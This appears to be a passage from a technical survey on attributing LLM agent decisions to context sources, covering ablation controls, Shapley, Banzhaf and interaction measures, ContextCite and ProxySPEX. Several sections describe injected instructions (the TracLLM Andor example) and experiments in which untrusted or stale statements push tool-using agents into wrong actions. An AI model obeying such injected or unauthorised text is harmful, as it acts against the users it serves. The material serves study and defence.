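Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, used this control on agents that answer questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of linked entities such as people and films. The agents visited ten to twelve entities per question but cited only about two. For each question, the researchers removed every entity the agent had cited and ran the agent again. In a separate condition, they removed an equally large random set of uncited material that the agent could plausibly have retrieved.

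They tested three versions of the agent: an unrestricted one, one that had to submit its evidence before its answer ("evidence first"), and one that could cite only entities it had visited ("visited only"). The table covers 25 questions.

| Agent | Accuracy before removal | After removing cited entities | After random removal | Answers changed: cited / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 76% | 36% | 84% | 76% / 30.7% |
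| Evidence first | 80% | 32% | 76% | 72% / 30.7% |
| Visited only | 72% | 40% | 80% | 68% / 36% |

Removing the cited entities changed 68% to 76% of answers. Random removals, the control, also changed about a third, so the cited entities account for roughly 30 to 45 points of the change. The difference in accuracy is even clearer, because random removal barely hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it.

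The improvement from 76% to 84% is a difference of only two questions out of 25. It is also unclear whether the random set consisted of text passages or entities, because its description refers to passages in one place and entities in another. If the random removals took out only passages, they disturbed the graph less than removing whole entities did.

In another condition, the experimenters removed all the entities that an agent had visited but not cited, typically eight to ten of them. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 68%, a much smaller drop than after removing the two or so cited entities. The number of entities removed therefore can't explain why removing the cited ones had such a large effect, although the uncited ones evidently contributed something.

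When a single source is removed from an ordinary context, the best random control is to remove another source of similar length, kind and position. For example, removing a one-line greeting is a poor control for removing a two-page policy.

### Removing cited evidence repeatedly

A model that loses one piece of evidence may turn to another. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked it to decide whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle it, and to cite the sentences it relied on. They then deleted the cited sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. The correct answer for every test claim was "support" or "refute", so a model that relies on the evidence should eventually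 switch to "not enough information".

Let $a_r$ be the share of claims that still receive the original correct label after $r$ rounds, with $a_0$ the share before any removal. The three measures, for $R$ rounds, are

$$\text{Immediate Sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad \text{End-State Retention} = 1 - \frac{a_R}{a_0}, \qquad \text{Ideal Offset} = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

Higher values mean stronger dependence on the evidence on all three measures. The name End-State Retention is misleading, since a high value means that few correct labels remain. Ideal Offset doesn't adjust for initial accuracy, so it favours inaccurate models. A model that starts at 50% accuracy and never changes an answer scores 50%, while a model that starts at 90% and also never changes an answer scores 10%.

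On FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, the results were as follows.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% | 62.8% |
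| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

When the results are converted back into shares of all claims, the ordinary Llama model labeled 83% correctly at first, about 47% after one removal and about 27% after four. Deng and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that current models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence provided, because Gemini and Qwen lost nearly all their correct labels in this table by the fourth round.

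Standard fine-tuning (further training on a task) raised accuracy to 96%, yet about 86% of the claims still received the correct label after four rounds of removing evidence. The training examples all included the evidence, so the model had not been trained to answer "not enough information". The correct labels may therefore have persisted partly because the model had learned to always choose one of the other labels, as well as because it remembered facts. Adding training examples with the evidence removed, and "not enough information" as the correct answer, almost eliminated this persistence with little loss of accuracy.

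Even the first removal is hard to interpret, because the experimenters remove only the sentences the model cites, which may not include all the evidence. The ordinary Llama model cited only 69% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, and the annotators had missed some evidence too, so useful sentences often remained in the text.

On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the Llama model's correct labels fell from 83% to about 43% after one removal, much as on FEVER. After four rounds, they had fallen to about 6%, compared with 27% on FEVER. The SciFact answers that stayed correct after the first removal probably depended largely on the remaining text, since removing more sentences should have made little difference if the model was relying on remembered facts. Memory is more likely to have contributed to the 27% on FEVER, where many claims concern well-known facts.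 This evidence is indirect, because a model may also become more likely to answer "not enough information" as text is removed.

### When removing a source changes nothing

If removing a source doesn't change the decision, the agent may have ignored that source, another source may contain the same information, or the model may have already learned it in training. The leave-one-out effect is near zero in all three cases.

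Replacing a source with a version that contradicts it can help show whether the agent ignored the source. If deleting a record had no effect but changing "lost in transit" to "delivered" alters the decision, the agent must have taken the record into account. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence that the agent ignored the record, since it may have read the contradiction and reasonably decided to trust its other sources.

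To check whether sources repeat each other, the experimenter has to remove several of them together. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give an example of how much a source's necessity and sufficiency can differ. They used a leave-one-out method to rank the passages given to Qwen3-32B. The top passage alone recovered 56% of the accuracy that the full context added, but removing it from the full context lost only 7% of that gain. The other passages could evidently supply most of what it contained.

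Testing for prior knowledge requires a run without any of the removable sources. If the model still reaches the same decision, at least some of the support comes from outside those sources. Terrenzi and colleagues asked their model all 30 of their original questions without any retrieved material. They excluded the five it answered correctly, so the table above covers the other 25. This screening is simple and worth doing, but it detects only knowledge that is sufficient by itself, and a model may know only part of an answer.

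Trinh and colleagues added the knowledge themselves, by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Their test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents that were new to the models. They scored the passages with four methods that estimate how the response depends on them, and checked whether the ranking of the passages stayed the same after fine-tuning.

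The original ranking mostly did not survive fine-tuning. The agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places have the most weight. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so in the worst cases the two rankings were almost unrelated. For the three methods that use the probability of the response, the scores also shifted downwards after fine-tuning, which would be expected if the model now depended less on the passages. But fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways, and a comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would show how much of the change in ranking comes from the new knowledge.

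Trinh and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to identify passages the model had already learned. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model did not. They converted each method's scores into guesses about whether a passage came from the fine-tuning documents. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. The methods weren't designed for this task, but the failure makes sense because a low score can also mean that a passage is irrelevant or that another passage repeats it.

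Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage which supports the correct answer should keep its score even if the model has since learned the same fact. The changed scores are therefore errors if they are meant to show support. If they are meant to show causal influence, the lower score is correct because the model no longer needs the passage.

When two sources are each adequate, a near-zero effect also doesn't show which one the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to label answers as coming from the context or from the model's memory. When either would have been enough, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. If the labels are right, models usually take a fact from the context even when it is also in their memory, and removing the context would not reveal this. However, the classifier performed worse when the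 correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage.

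## Sources that repeat or complete one another

Two sources are *redundant* if each can support the decision without the other, and *complementary* if their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a model is asked when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text gives the date, and another is an injected instruction to output that same date. Removing either text leaves the other, so both can have a leave-one-out effect near zero. In the second, the model is asked whether Alice or Charlie is taller. According to one text, Alice is taller than Bob, and according to another, Bob is taller than Charlie. Removing either text leaves too little information to answer the question, but each text would have little effect if tested alone.

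The experimenter has to score combinations of sources, because removing one source at a time misses sources that repeat one another, and testing each source alone misses those that complete one another.

### The refund case in eight combinations

In a new version of the refund case, again with invented numbers, the agent often refunds a reported loss even without the policy, perhaps because it learned in training that shops usually do. A is the courier record, B is the warehouse message that repeats it, and C is the refund policy.

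| Sources present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Removing A and B together lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, a fall of 0.8, which is four times the effect of removing C, the policy. The leave-one-out effects are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, which makes the policy look like the only source that matters.

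### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value averages what a source adds over every sequence in which the sources could join the context. Three sources have six sequences:

| Sequence of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
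| Average | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

These sequences only determine which combinations to compare. Whenever a source is present, it keeps its usual place in the prompt, so "B joins before A" does not mean that the agent reads B first. (Values that depend on presentation order need a different calculation.)

The same average written as a formula, for $n$ sources, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

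The fraction is the share of sequences in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The values must add up to the total effect of all the sources, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A source that never adds anything gets zero. Sources that play the same role get the same value. If the score is the sum of two other scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for those two scores. These conditions describe a fair division, so the Shapley value is better for working out each source's share of the effect than for predicting what would happen if somebody disconnected the warehouse feed.

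The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, drops the first condition. It gives every combination of the other sources equal weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The courier record adds 0.6 to an empty context, 0 when B is present, 0.8 when C is present and 0 when both are present. Its Banzhaf value is the average of these four effects, 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. B also gets 0.35 and C gets 0.15. The three values sum to 0.85, more than the total effect of 0.8, so they are not shares of that effect.

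The Shapley and Banzhaf values are nearly the same with three sources, but they differ more as the number of sources grows. With eight sources, the Shapley value gives each size of combination a weight of one eighth, so a source's leave-one-out effect gets one eighth of the weight. The Banzhaf value averages 128 equally weighted terms, one of which is the leave-one-out effect, and most of the weight goes to contexts with about half of the sources missing.

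The Banzhaf value has an advantage when the division into sources is somewhat arbitrary. If an experimenter merges two sources, the merged source's Banzhaf value is exactly the sum of the two old ones. A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 0.35, and merging them gives a single report with a value of 0.7. The merged report's Shapley value is also 0.7, but the separate Shapley values of A and B sum to only 0.667. Splitting the report of the loss into A and B is enough to raise the policy's Shapley value from 0.1 to 0.133.

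### Measuring the overlap itself

Shapley and Banzhaf values give each source one number. An *interaction* instead gives a number to a group, for the part of its joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for:

$$I(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

For a pair, this is $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$. The refund case gives:

| Group | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
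|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The −0.6 for A and B reflects redundancy, since each report adds 0.6 alone but the second adds nothing to the first. The 0.2 for each report with the policy reflects complementarity, because the policy has no effect until the agent has a loss to apply it to. The policy can strengthen the case through either report but does so only once, so the −0.2 for all three removes the double count. The seven numbers sum to 0.8.

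Dividing each interaction equally among its members produces the Shapley values. For A, that is 0.6 − 0.6/2 + 0.2/2 − 0.2/3 = 0.333. The Banzhaf value assigns each member half of a pair's interaction but only a quarter of a triple's. One quarter of the −0.2 is therefore left unassigned, which is why the Banzhaf values sum to 0.85.

Whether two sources count as complementary can depend on the score. Suppose the probability of the agent's decision is 0.1 with neither source, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction is +0.4 on the probability scale but zero on the log-probability scale, because each source triples the probability whether or not the other is present. An experimenter should therefore state which score was used when reporting an interaction.

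Interactions are also harder to measure than averages. If the experimenter estimates each of the eight probabilities from 100 runs, the standard error of A's Shapley value is about 0.026, which is small compared with the value itself, 0.333. The three-way interaction adds and subtracts all eight estimates at full weight, so its standard error is about 0.10, and its true value of −0.2 is less than two standard errors from zero. The 800 runs would probably be enough to show that A matters, but might well be too few to detect the three-way interaction.

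### What equal shares can hide

Equal Shapley values do not show how two sources work together. In each of these invented cases, the probability of approval is 0.1 without either source and 0.9 with both:

| | First alone | Second alone | Shapley values | Leave-one-out effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 | −0.8 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |
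| Complementary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.8 | +0.8 |

Stopping the approval requires removing both sources in the first case and only one in the last, but the Shapley values are the same.

A source's Shapley value already contains its part of every interaction. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that standard pairwise interaction measures split the Shapley value into a source's own effect plus half of its interaction with each of the other sources. They also propose calculating these parts by fixing one source as present, treating its Shapley value as the payoff of a new game among the remaining sources, and measuring how much each of them raises or lowers it.

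In the refund case, this splits the courier record's 0.333 into 0.6 of its own, −0.333 because of the warehouse message and +0.067 because of the policy. The policy's 0.133 includes none of its own and comes from the two reports, 0.067 from each. From these parts, an auditor would know that the courier record is a strong source with a duplicate, and that the policy affects the decision only in combination with the reports.

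Averaging can also hide a source that matters in only a few combinations. In the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, a text contributes much more when its partner is present, and any average includes many combinations without the partner. Wang and colleagues therefore average only the largest contributions, for instance the top 20%. In the refund case, each source has four combinations, and keeping only the largest contribution gives A and B 0.8 each and C 0.2. These numbers sum to far more than 0.8, so they cannot be read as shares of the total, but they are useful for finding every text that could have produced the output.

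### How far a source is from being decisive

Sometimes the question is about a yes-or-no decision. A source's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the source becomes decisive. The other changes must leave the decision as it was, and removing the source must then reverse it. A source that is already decisive has $k = 0$ and a responsibility of 1. A source that no set of changes can make decisive gets 0.

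The agent counts as approving when its probability of approval is above 0.5. Removing A from the full context leaves the probability at 0.9, so A is not decisive. If B is removed first, the probability is still 0.9, but removing A then lowers it to 0.1. A has a responsibility of 1/2 because one other source had to be removed before A became decisive, and the same is true of B. C has a responsibility of 0 because removing it never changes the decision. Without C, the probability is still 0.7 if either report is present, and with neither report the agent does not approve, with or without C.

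This measure distinguishes two of the cases that get the same Shapley values. Two redundant sources get 1/2 each, and two complementary ones get 1 each. However, the scores depend heavily on the probability threshold for "approve". If it is 0.8, removing the policy alone reverses the decision, and the policy's responsibility rises from 0 to 1 even though the agent behaves the same way.

| Measure | A | B | C | Question it answers |
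|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | How much support disappears if only this source goes? |
| Effect alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | How much does this source add to an empty context? |
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 | What is its share of the total effect? |
| Banzhaf value | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | How much does it add on average, if each other source is as likely to be present as absent? |
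| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | How many other changes would make it decisive? |

The interaction between A and B, −0.6, measures how much their effects overlap. None of these measures shows whether the agent was allowed to rely on a source. In the *Andor* example, the genuine text and the injected instruction could get identical values on all of them.

### Duplicating every agent

The same calculations work when the parts are whole agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) had three agents answer different parts of a medical question and then joined their answers. A language model graded the result against a rubric of weighted criteria. The model could grade any subset of the agents' answers, so the researchers could compute exact Shapley values from the seven non-empty combinations.

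In their extreme case, three agents all give the same perfect answer, and any one of them is enough to earn the full 14 points. The Shapley value splits the points equally, giving each agent 14/3 (about 4.67), while leave-one-out gives each agent 0 because the other two still earn all 14.

They also imagine a clone of every agent in 50 medical cases, and add each clone's credit to that of its original. Leave-one-out's rank correlation with the exact Shapley values drops from 0.575 without clones to zero with them, because removing any agent leaves its clone to do the same work. The drop follows from arithmetic and would occur for any set of agents with perfect clones. The comparison does not show how other methods handle duplication, since their figures are the same as in the test without clones.

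In one ordinary case, the Shapley values were 3 for agent A, 11 for B and 0 for C, while the leave-one-out effects were 0, 8 and 0. If C contributed nothing to any combination, A alone must have earned 6 points, B alone 14, and the two together also 14. Leave-one-out missed A entirely because everything A supplied was already in B's answer. This is partial redundancy, which is probably much more common than perfect clones, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as a failure that occurs even without redundancy.

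### Four fields of a prompt

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated exact Banzhaf values in a study of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. In a typical prompt, the model reads that a spinner stopped at 10, then answers two questions: whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than 10, and what the percentage is. Another version uses 65 instead of 10. The prompt has four fields: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number. Including or omitting each field gives 16 combinations, few enough to score them all.

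The score was the log-probability of each possible answer from "0%" to "100%". Valencia-Clavijo calculated the number's Banzhaf value for each answer and averaged the 101 values. He also calculated the model's expected estimate from the answers' probabilities. He did this for six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on five questions with two pairs of numbers each.

The higher number usually raised the expected estimate. For Gemma-2B on the question about South American countries, the estimate rose from 23.4% to 52.1%, and the number's average Banzhaf value rose by 2.45 nats. For GPT-Neo-125M, the expected estimate rose in all ten comparisons, but the number's average Banzhaf value fell in eight of them.

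Valencia-Clavijo treats this as a mismatch between behaviour and attribution, and subtracts points for such mismatches in a combined score of susceptibility to anchoring. The two results are compatible, though. An average over all 101 answers measures whether the anchor made percentages in general more likely, but not which percentages gained. A model's estimate can therefore rise even if every percentage becomes slightly less likely relative to other text. Exact calculation over all 16 combinations removes sampling error, but the score still doesn't measure the anchor's effect on the estimate. The expected estimate could have served as the score $v(S)$ for that purpose.

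### Evidence that matters once other evidence is gone

Liao and colleagues scored every combination of sources on a much larger scale. They wrote 250 of their 450 tasks and adapted the other 200 from two benchmarks for tool-using agents. Each task has eight removable sources, such as the user's request, a trusted lookup, an old memory or a note from outside. This gives 256 combinations for each decision, and about 1.4 million scores in total across four open-weight models.

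For every decision, they labeled each source as valid, invalid or neutral. A *valid* source has the authority to settle the decision and supports the correct answer. An *invalid* source lacks that authority and offers a competing answer. All other sources are *neutral*, including an unauthorised source that supports the correct answer.

Their main experiment adds a single statement to a context that already holds all the valid and neutral sources, and relabels that statement as trusted or untrusted. It does not use the combinations. The statement can support the correct action or compete with it. If the correct tool exchanges items, a supporting statement might be that the customer requests an exchange, and a competing one that the agent should cancel the order instead. Across five models and 6,750 pairs of prompts, changing the label changed the tool or argument in 1.7% of pairs with a supporting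 statement and 5.4% of pairs with a competing one.

The 5.4% is not an error rate. A model that ignores untrusted statements ought to act differently when the label changes. In 4.0% of pairs, switching from trusted to untrusted turned a wrong action into the correct one, and in 1.2% it did the reverse. The error rates show more directly how much the untrusted statements got through:

| Added statement | Wrong actions |
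|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Supporting, trusted | 5.7% |
| Supporting, untrusted | 6.0% |
| Competing, trusted | 12.2% |
| Competing, untrusted | 9.5% |

A competing statement with an untrusted label raised the error rate by 2.8 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's error rate went from 20.5% to 28.1%, while the smallest Qwen model made slightly fewer errors with the statement than without it. All these prompts included an explicit rule about which sources may settle a decision. Without the rule, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement rose to 14.9%.

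A second experiment tests the agent in three contexts for each valid source: the full context, a "mixed" context without that source, and a "clean" context that also lacks all the invalid sources. In one task, the current user authorises two bags, but the agent's memory contains an old preference for four. The smallest Qwen model booked two bags with the full context, four when only the authorisation was missing, and two again when the old preference was missing as well. The old preference had no effect while the authorisation was present, so removing only that preference from the full context would have made it look harmless.

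This pattern of correct, wrong and correct again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 3.0%). Across the four models, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1%. The pattern does not show which invalid source was responsible, because the clean context removes all of them at once.

The smallest Qwen model with the rule about authority showed the opposite pattern, with 26.5% of actions wrong in the mixed context and 27.7% in the clean one. Removing the invalid sources therefore made correct actions wrong slightly more often than it corrected wrong ones. Some of the 2.4% may reflect how unstable the model's choice becomes when it lacks the evidence it needs. Removing the same number of neutral sources instead would have shown how much of the 2.4% comes from this instability.

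### What the 256 combinations added

Liao and colleagues used the combinations to test whether invalid sources appear in strong interactions more often than expected from their number. For each decision, they calculated the 92 interactions of up to three sources, kept the 50 strongest, and credited invalid sources in proportion to their number in each group. They then shuffled the valid and invalid labels 500 times to estimate the share expected by chance.

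The study measured interactions between sources in three ways. In the refund case, the interaction between A and C is 0.2 if B is absent and 0 if B is present. Adding sources to an empty context therefore gives 0.2, removing them from the full context gives 0, and averaging over both backgrounds gives 0.1. In the study, the share of interactions attributed to invalid (unauthorised) sources exceeded chance by 2.7 percentage points both when starting from the empty context and when averaging over backgrounds, but was 0.4 points below chance near the full context.

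Even the 2.7 points may have little to do with authority. Invalid sources had a share 1.8 points lower than other sources that played the same competing role.

One of their detailed cases suggests another explanation. The correct store credit is CR-4248, and two invalid sources mention an expired credit, CR-1248, which differs by one digit. The strongest interactions, in summed log-odds, are +39.4 for the valid record and both invalid sources together, −37.9 for the valid record with one of them, and −36.4 for the two invalid ones. Three fully redundant sources would produce this pattern, with a large positive effect for each source alone, an equally large negative interaction for each pair and a positive one for the triple. In an otherwise empty context, any of the three sources probably makes the correct string far more likely by showing what a credit number looks like. A case about order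 numbers has the same pattern, with interactions of about 49 in size. These large interactions may therefore measure help with the format rather than competition over the answer.

The simpler measures were also better at predicting which comparisons would have different actions in the mixed and clean contexts. The size of the change in score reached an AUROC of 0.849, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking, compared with 0.813 for the share based on interactions. Adding the share to the simpler measure raised the AUROC only to 0.868. The researchers therefore recommend using interactions to find combinations that deserve a closer look.

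Three outside annotators relabeled 300 decisions without seeing the original labels. All three chose the same label, out of four, for 67.1% of the sources. Agreement on whether a source was invalid was 85.4%, with a kappa of 0.626 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect). Their consensus matched the original labels in 78.9% of cases. The contrast between sparse and full contexts remained with the new labels, but the researchers did not use them to repeat the removal experiment that produced the 2.4% figure.

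In another check, they shuffled the eight sources twice. The share of interaction strength in groups with an invalid source, about a third on average, changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for any model and set of tasks. This rules out a simple effect of fixed positions on the average, but order could still change individual decisions, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel.

Liao and colleagues stress that they deliberately filled their tasks with conflicting evidence, so the rates don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The division into eight sources and the labels were human choices, and the trusted or untrusted label was a line of text, not a real retrieval or memory system. Exact scoring of all combinations is also practical only for a short list of sources. (Longer lists require approximation.)

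### Prompts the agent would never meet

Every measure that uses small combinations of sources can include contexts that a deployed agent might never see, such as one warehouse message and no policy. The model may behave erratically in these contexts, so an average that includes them may reflect the experimental setup rather than the agent's behaviour in deployment. In the refund case, 0.2 of the courier record's Shapley value of 0.333 comes from adding it to an empty context.

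In the anchoring study, such prompts could be odd because the template left a blank wherever a field was absent. A prompt without the number contained a sentence like "The spinner stopped at.", and a prompt with only the number consisted of "10." and "10?". A quarter of the number's Banzhaf value comes from the two combinations that have neither the scene nor the comparison.

One reply is that agents do meet incomplete contexts, because searches fail, tools time out and software drops old messages. In the task with the two bags, one missing authorisation was enough to expose the stale memory. This is a good argument for removing one or two sources that could plausibly go missing, but a much weaker one for removing seven out of eight.

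It also helps to leave in place any source the agent always has. If the shop's software loads the policy into every context, the test should keep the policy and vary only reports A and B. Each report then has a Shapley value of 0.4.

Experimenters can also test whether the gaps left by removed sources affect the result. For 90 decisions, Liao and colleagues replaced each missing source with a placeholder naming its kind. The average share of interactions involving invalid sources barely changed, from 35.8% to 35.3%. But the two versions differed by an average of 7.4 points on individual decisions, so the check gives more reassurance about averages than about any single decision.

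Jiang and colleagues suggest that joining different subsets of answers makes the grading less consistent, because the grader sees contexts of different lengths. When they graded everything three times, the grades for the full set split two to one on 5.3% of criteria, while 22.3% had such a split for at least one subset. But there are seven subsets, and if each independently had a 5.3% chance of a split, about 32% of criteria would have at least one. These figures are not evidence that smaller subsets are harder to grade.

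Weighting each combination of sources by how often it occurs answers the objection most directly. Suppose the policy is always present and the warehouse message is missing in 5% of real cases. The courier record adds 0.8 when the message is missing and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If the message is missing half the time, its average contribution is 0.4.

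## Estimating dependence when there are many sources

Scoring every combination is feasible with eight removable sources, but an agent that has been working for a while may have dozens, because every message, tool result and retrieved passage can count as a source. The table shows how many evaluations each calculation takes. An evaluation means scoring the decision in one context, with a single pass through the model or a batch of runs.

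| Calculation | Evaluations for $n$ sources | 8 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects | $n+1$ | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Shapley estimates from 100 sampled sequences | $100(n-1)+2$ | 702 | 1,902 | 9,902 |
| All combinations | $2^n$ | 256 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{30}$ |

The experimenter can estimate Shapley values by averaging what each source adds over a random sample of sequences instead of all of them. With $n$ sources, each sequence takes about $n$ evaluations. For eight sources, 100 sequences take about 800 evaluations, which is more than the 256 needed to score every combination, unless the software reuses the scores of combinations that come up again.

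The estimate's precision depends on how much a source's contribution varies between sequences. In the refund case, the courier record adds anything from 0 to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so 100 sequences give a standard error of about 0.034. Halving that error takes 400 sequences.

### A linear model of random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper estimate in 2024. ContextCite removes random sets of sources and fits a simple formula to the results:

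1. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with probability one half.
2. Compute the probability of the original response with only that subset in the context, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this for $m$ subsets.
4. Fit a linear model in which every source that is present adds a fixed amount $w_i$ to the log-odds, and use the weights $w_i$ as the sources' scores.

If $g(S)$ is the log-odds of the response with the subset $S$, the fit chooses the intercept $b$ and the weights to minimise

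$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl(g(S_k) - b - \sum_{i \in S_k} w_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term is the LASSO penalty, which reduces the number of ablations needed by setting many of the weights to exactly zero. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and they fitted the formula to only 32 random ablations. Ordinary least squares would have infinitely many solutions with so little data. The penalty selects a solution with few non-zero weights, which works if only a few sources matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both changed the log-odds by nearly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

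So the method assumes that few sources matter and that their effects are additive. The second assumption fails in the refund case. An unpenalised least-squares fit to all eight probabilities has an intercept of 0.2 and slopes of 0.35 for the courier record (A), 0.35 for the warehouse message (B) and 0.15 for the policy (C). The last row of the table adds one interaction term between A and B.

| Sources present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
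|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Linear model | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Linear model with an A–B term | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.175 | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The linear model predicts a probability of 1.05 for the full context, which is impossible, and 0.35 for the policy alone, where the true value is 0.1. It also predicts that removing the courier record from the full context lowers the probability by 0.35, although the true effect is zero. The slopes are still correct as Banzhaf values, which a linear fit always produces when it gives every combination equal weight. Each slope is a source's average effect across all combinations of the other sources, so it does not necessarily predict the effect of removing that source from the full context.

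Fitting log-odds, as ContextCite does, keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. Fitted to the same eight scores, the model now predicts 0.95 for the full context and 0.32 for the policy alone. But it still predicts a drop to 0.75 when the courier record is removed, because changing the scale does not remove the redundancy.

The penalty can also hide a source's influence. On these eight probabilities, it reduces every slope by the same amount, stopping at zero. A penalty that takes off 0.15 leaves a slope of 0.20 for each report and zero for the policy, even though the policy is the only source whose removal changes the probability. An experimenter who gets a weight of zero should therefore check whether it stays at zero with a weaker penalty and more ablations.

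### Adding the interactions back

One way to judge the fit is the share of the variation in the scores that the model explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S (\hat v(S) - v(S))^2}{\sum_S (v(S) - \bar v)^2}$$

Here $\hat v(S)$ is the predicted score and $\bar v$ is the average of the true scores. $R^2$ is 0.67 for the linear refund model and 0.98 once it includes the A–B term. That term, one of four possible interactions, explains nearly all the variation the linear model missed, but the experimenter has to know which one to add. With 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to choose from.

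*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important interactions without listing every possible one. It replaces random sets of inputs with a placeholder and scores the model's output, much like ContextCite, but then fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree can represent the redundancy between the courier record and the warehouse message by splitting first on whether the record is present, and then on whether the message is present only if the record is missing. An exact calculation then converts the trees into a list of interactions, and the experimenter keeps the strongest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks. Shapley and Banzhaf values can be computed from this list without calling the language model again.

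The trees build up interactions among many sources from interactions among fewer, so the method assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three sources matter jointly, the pairs among them usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For the strongest interactions, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member were also among the strongest. But these tests used DistilBERT and CLIP, which are far smaller and simpler than the models that run agents.

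The hierarchy assumption can fail. Suppose an agent raises an alarm when exactly one of two ledgers lists a payment. Each ledger's effect is zero when averaged over the presence and absence of the other, so there is no single-ledger effect to guide the trees to the interaction between the two. In Butler and colleagues' simulations, the trees did poorly on functions with few interactions but no hierarchy.

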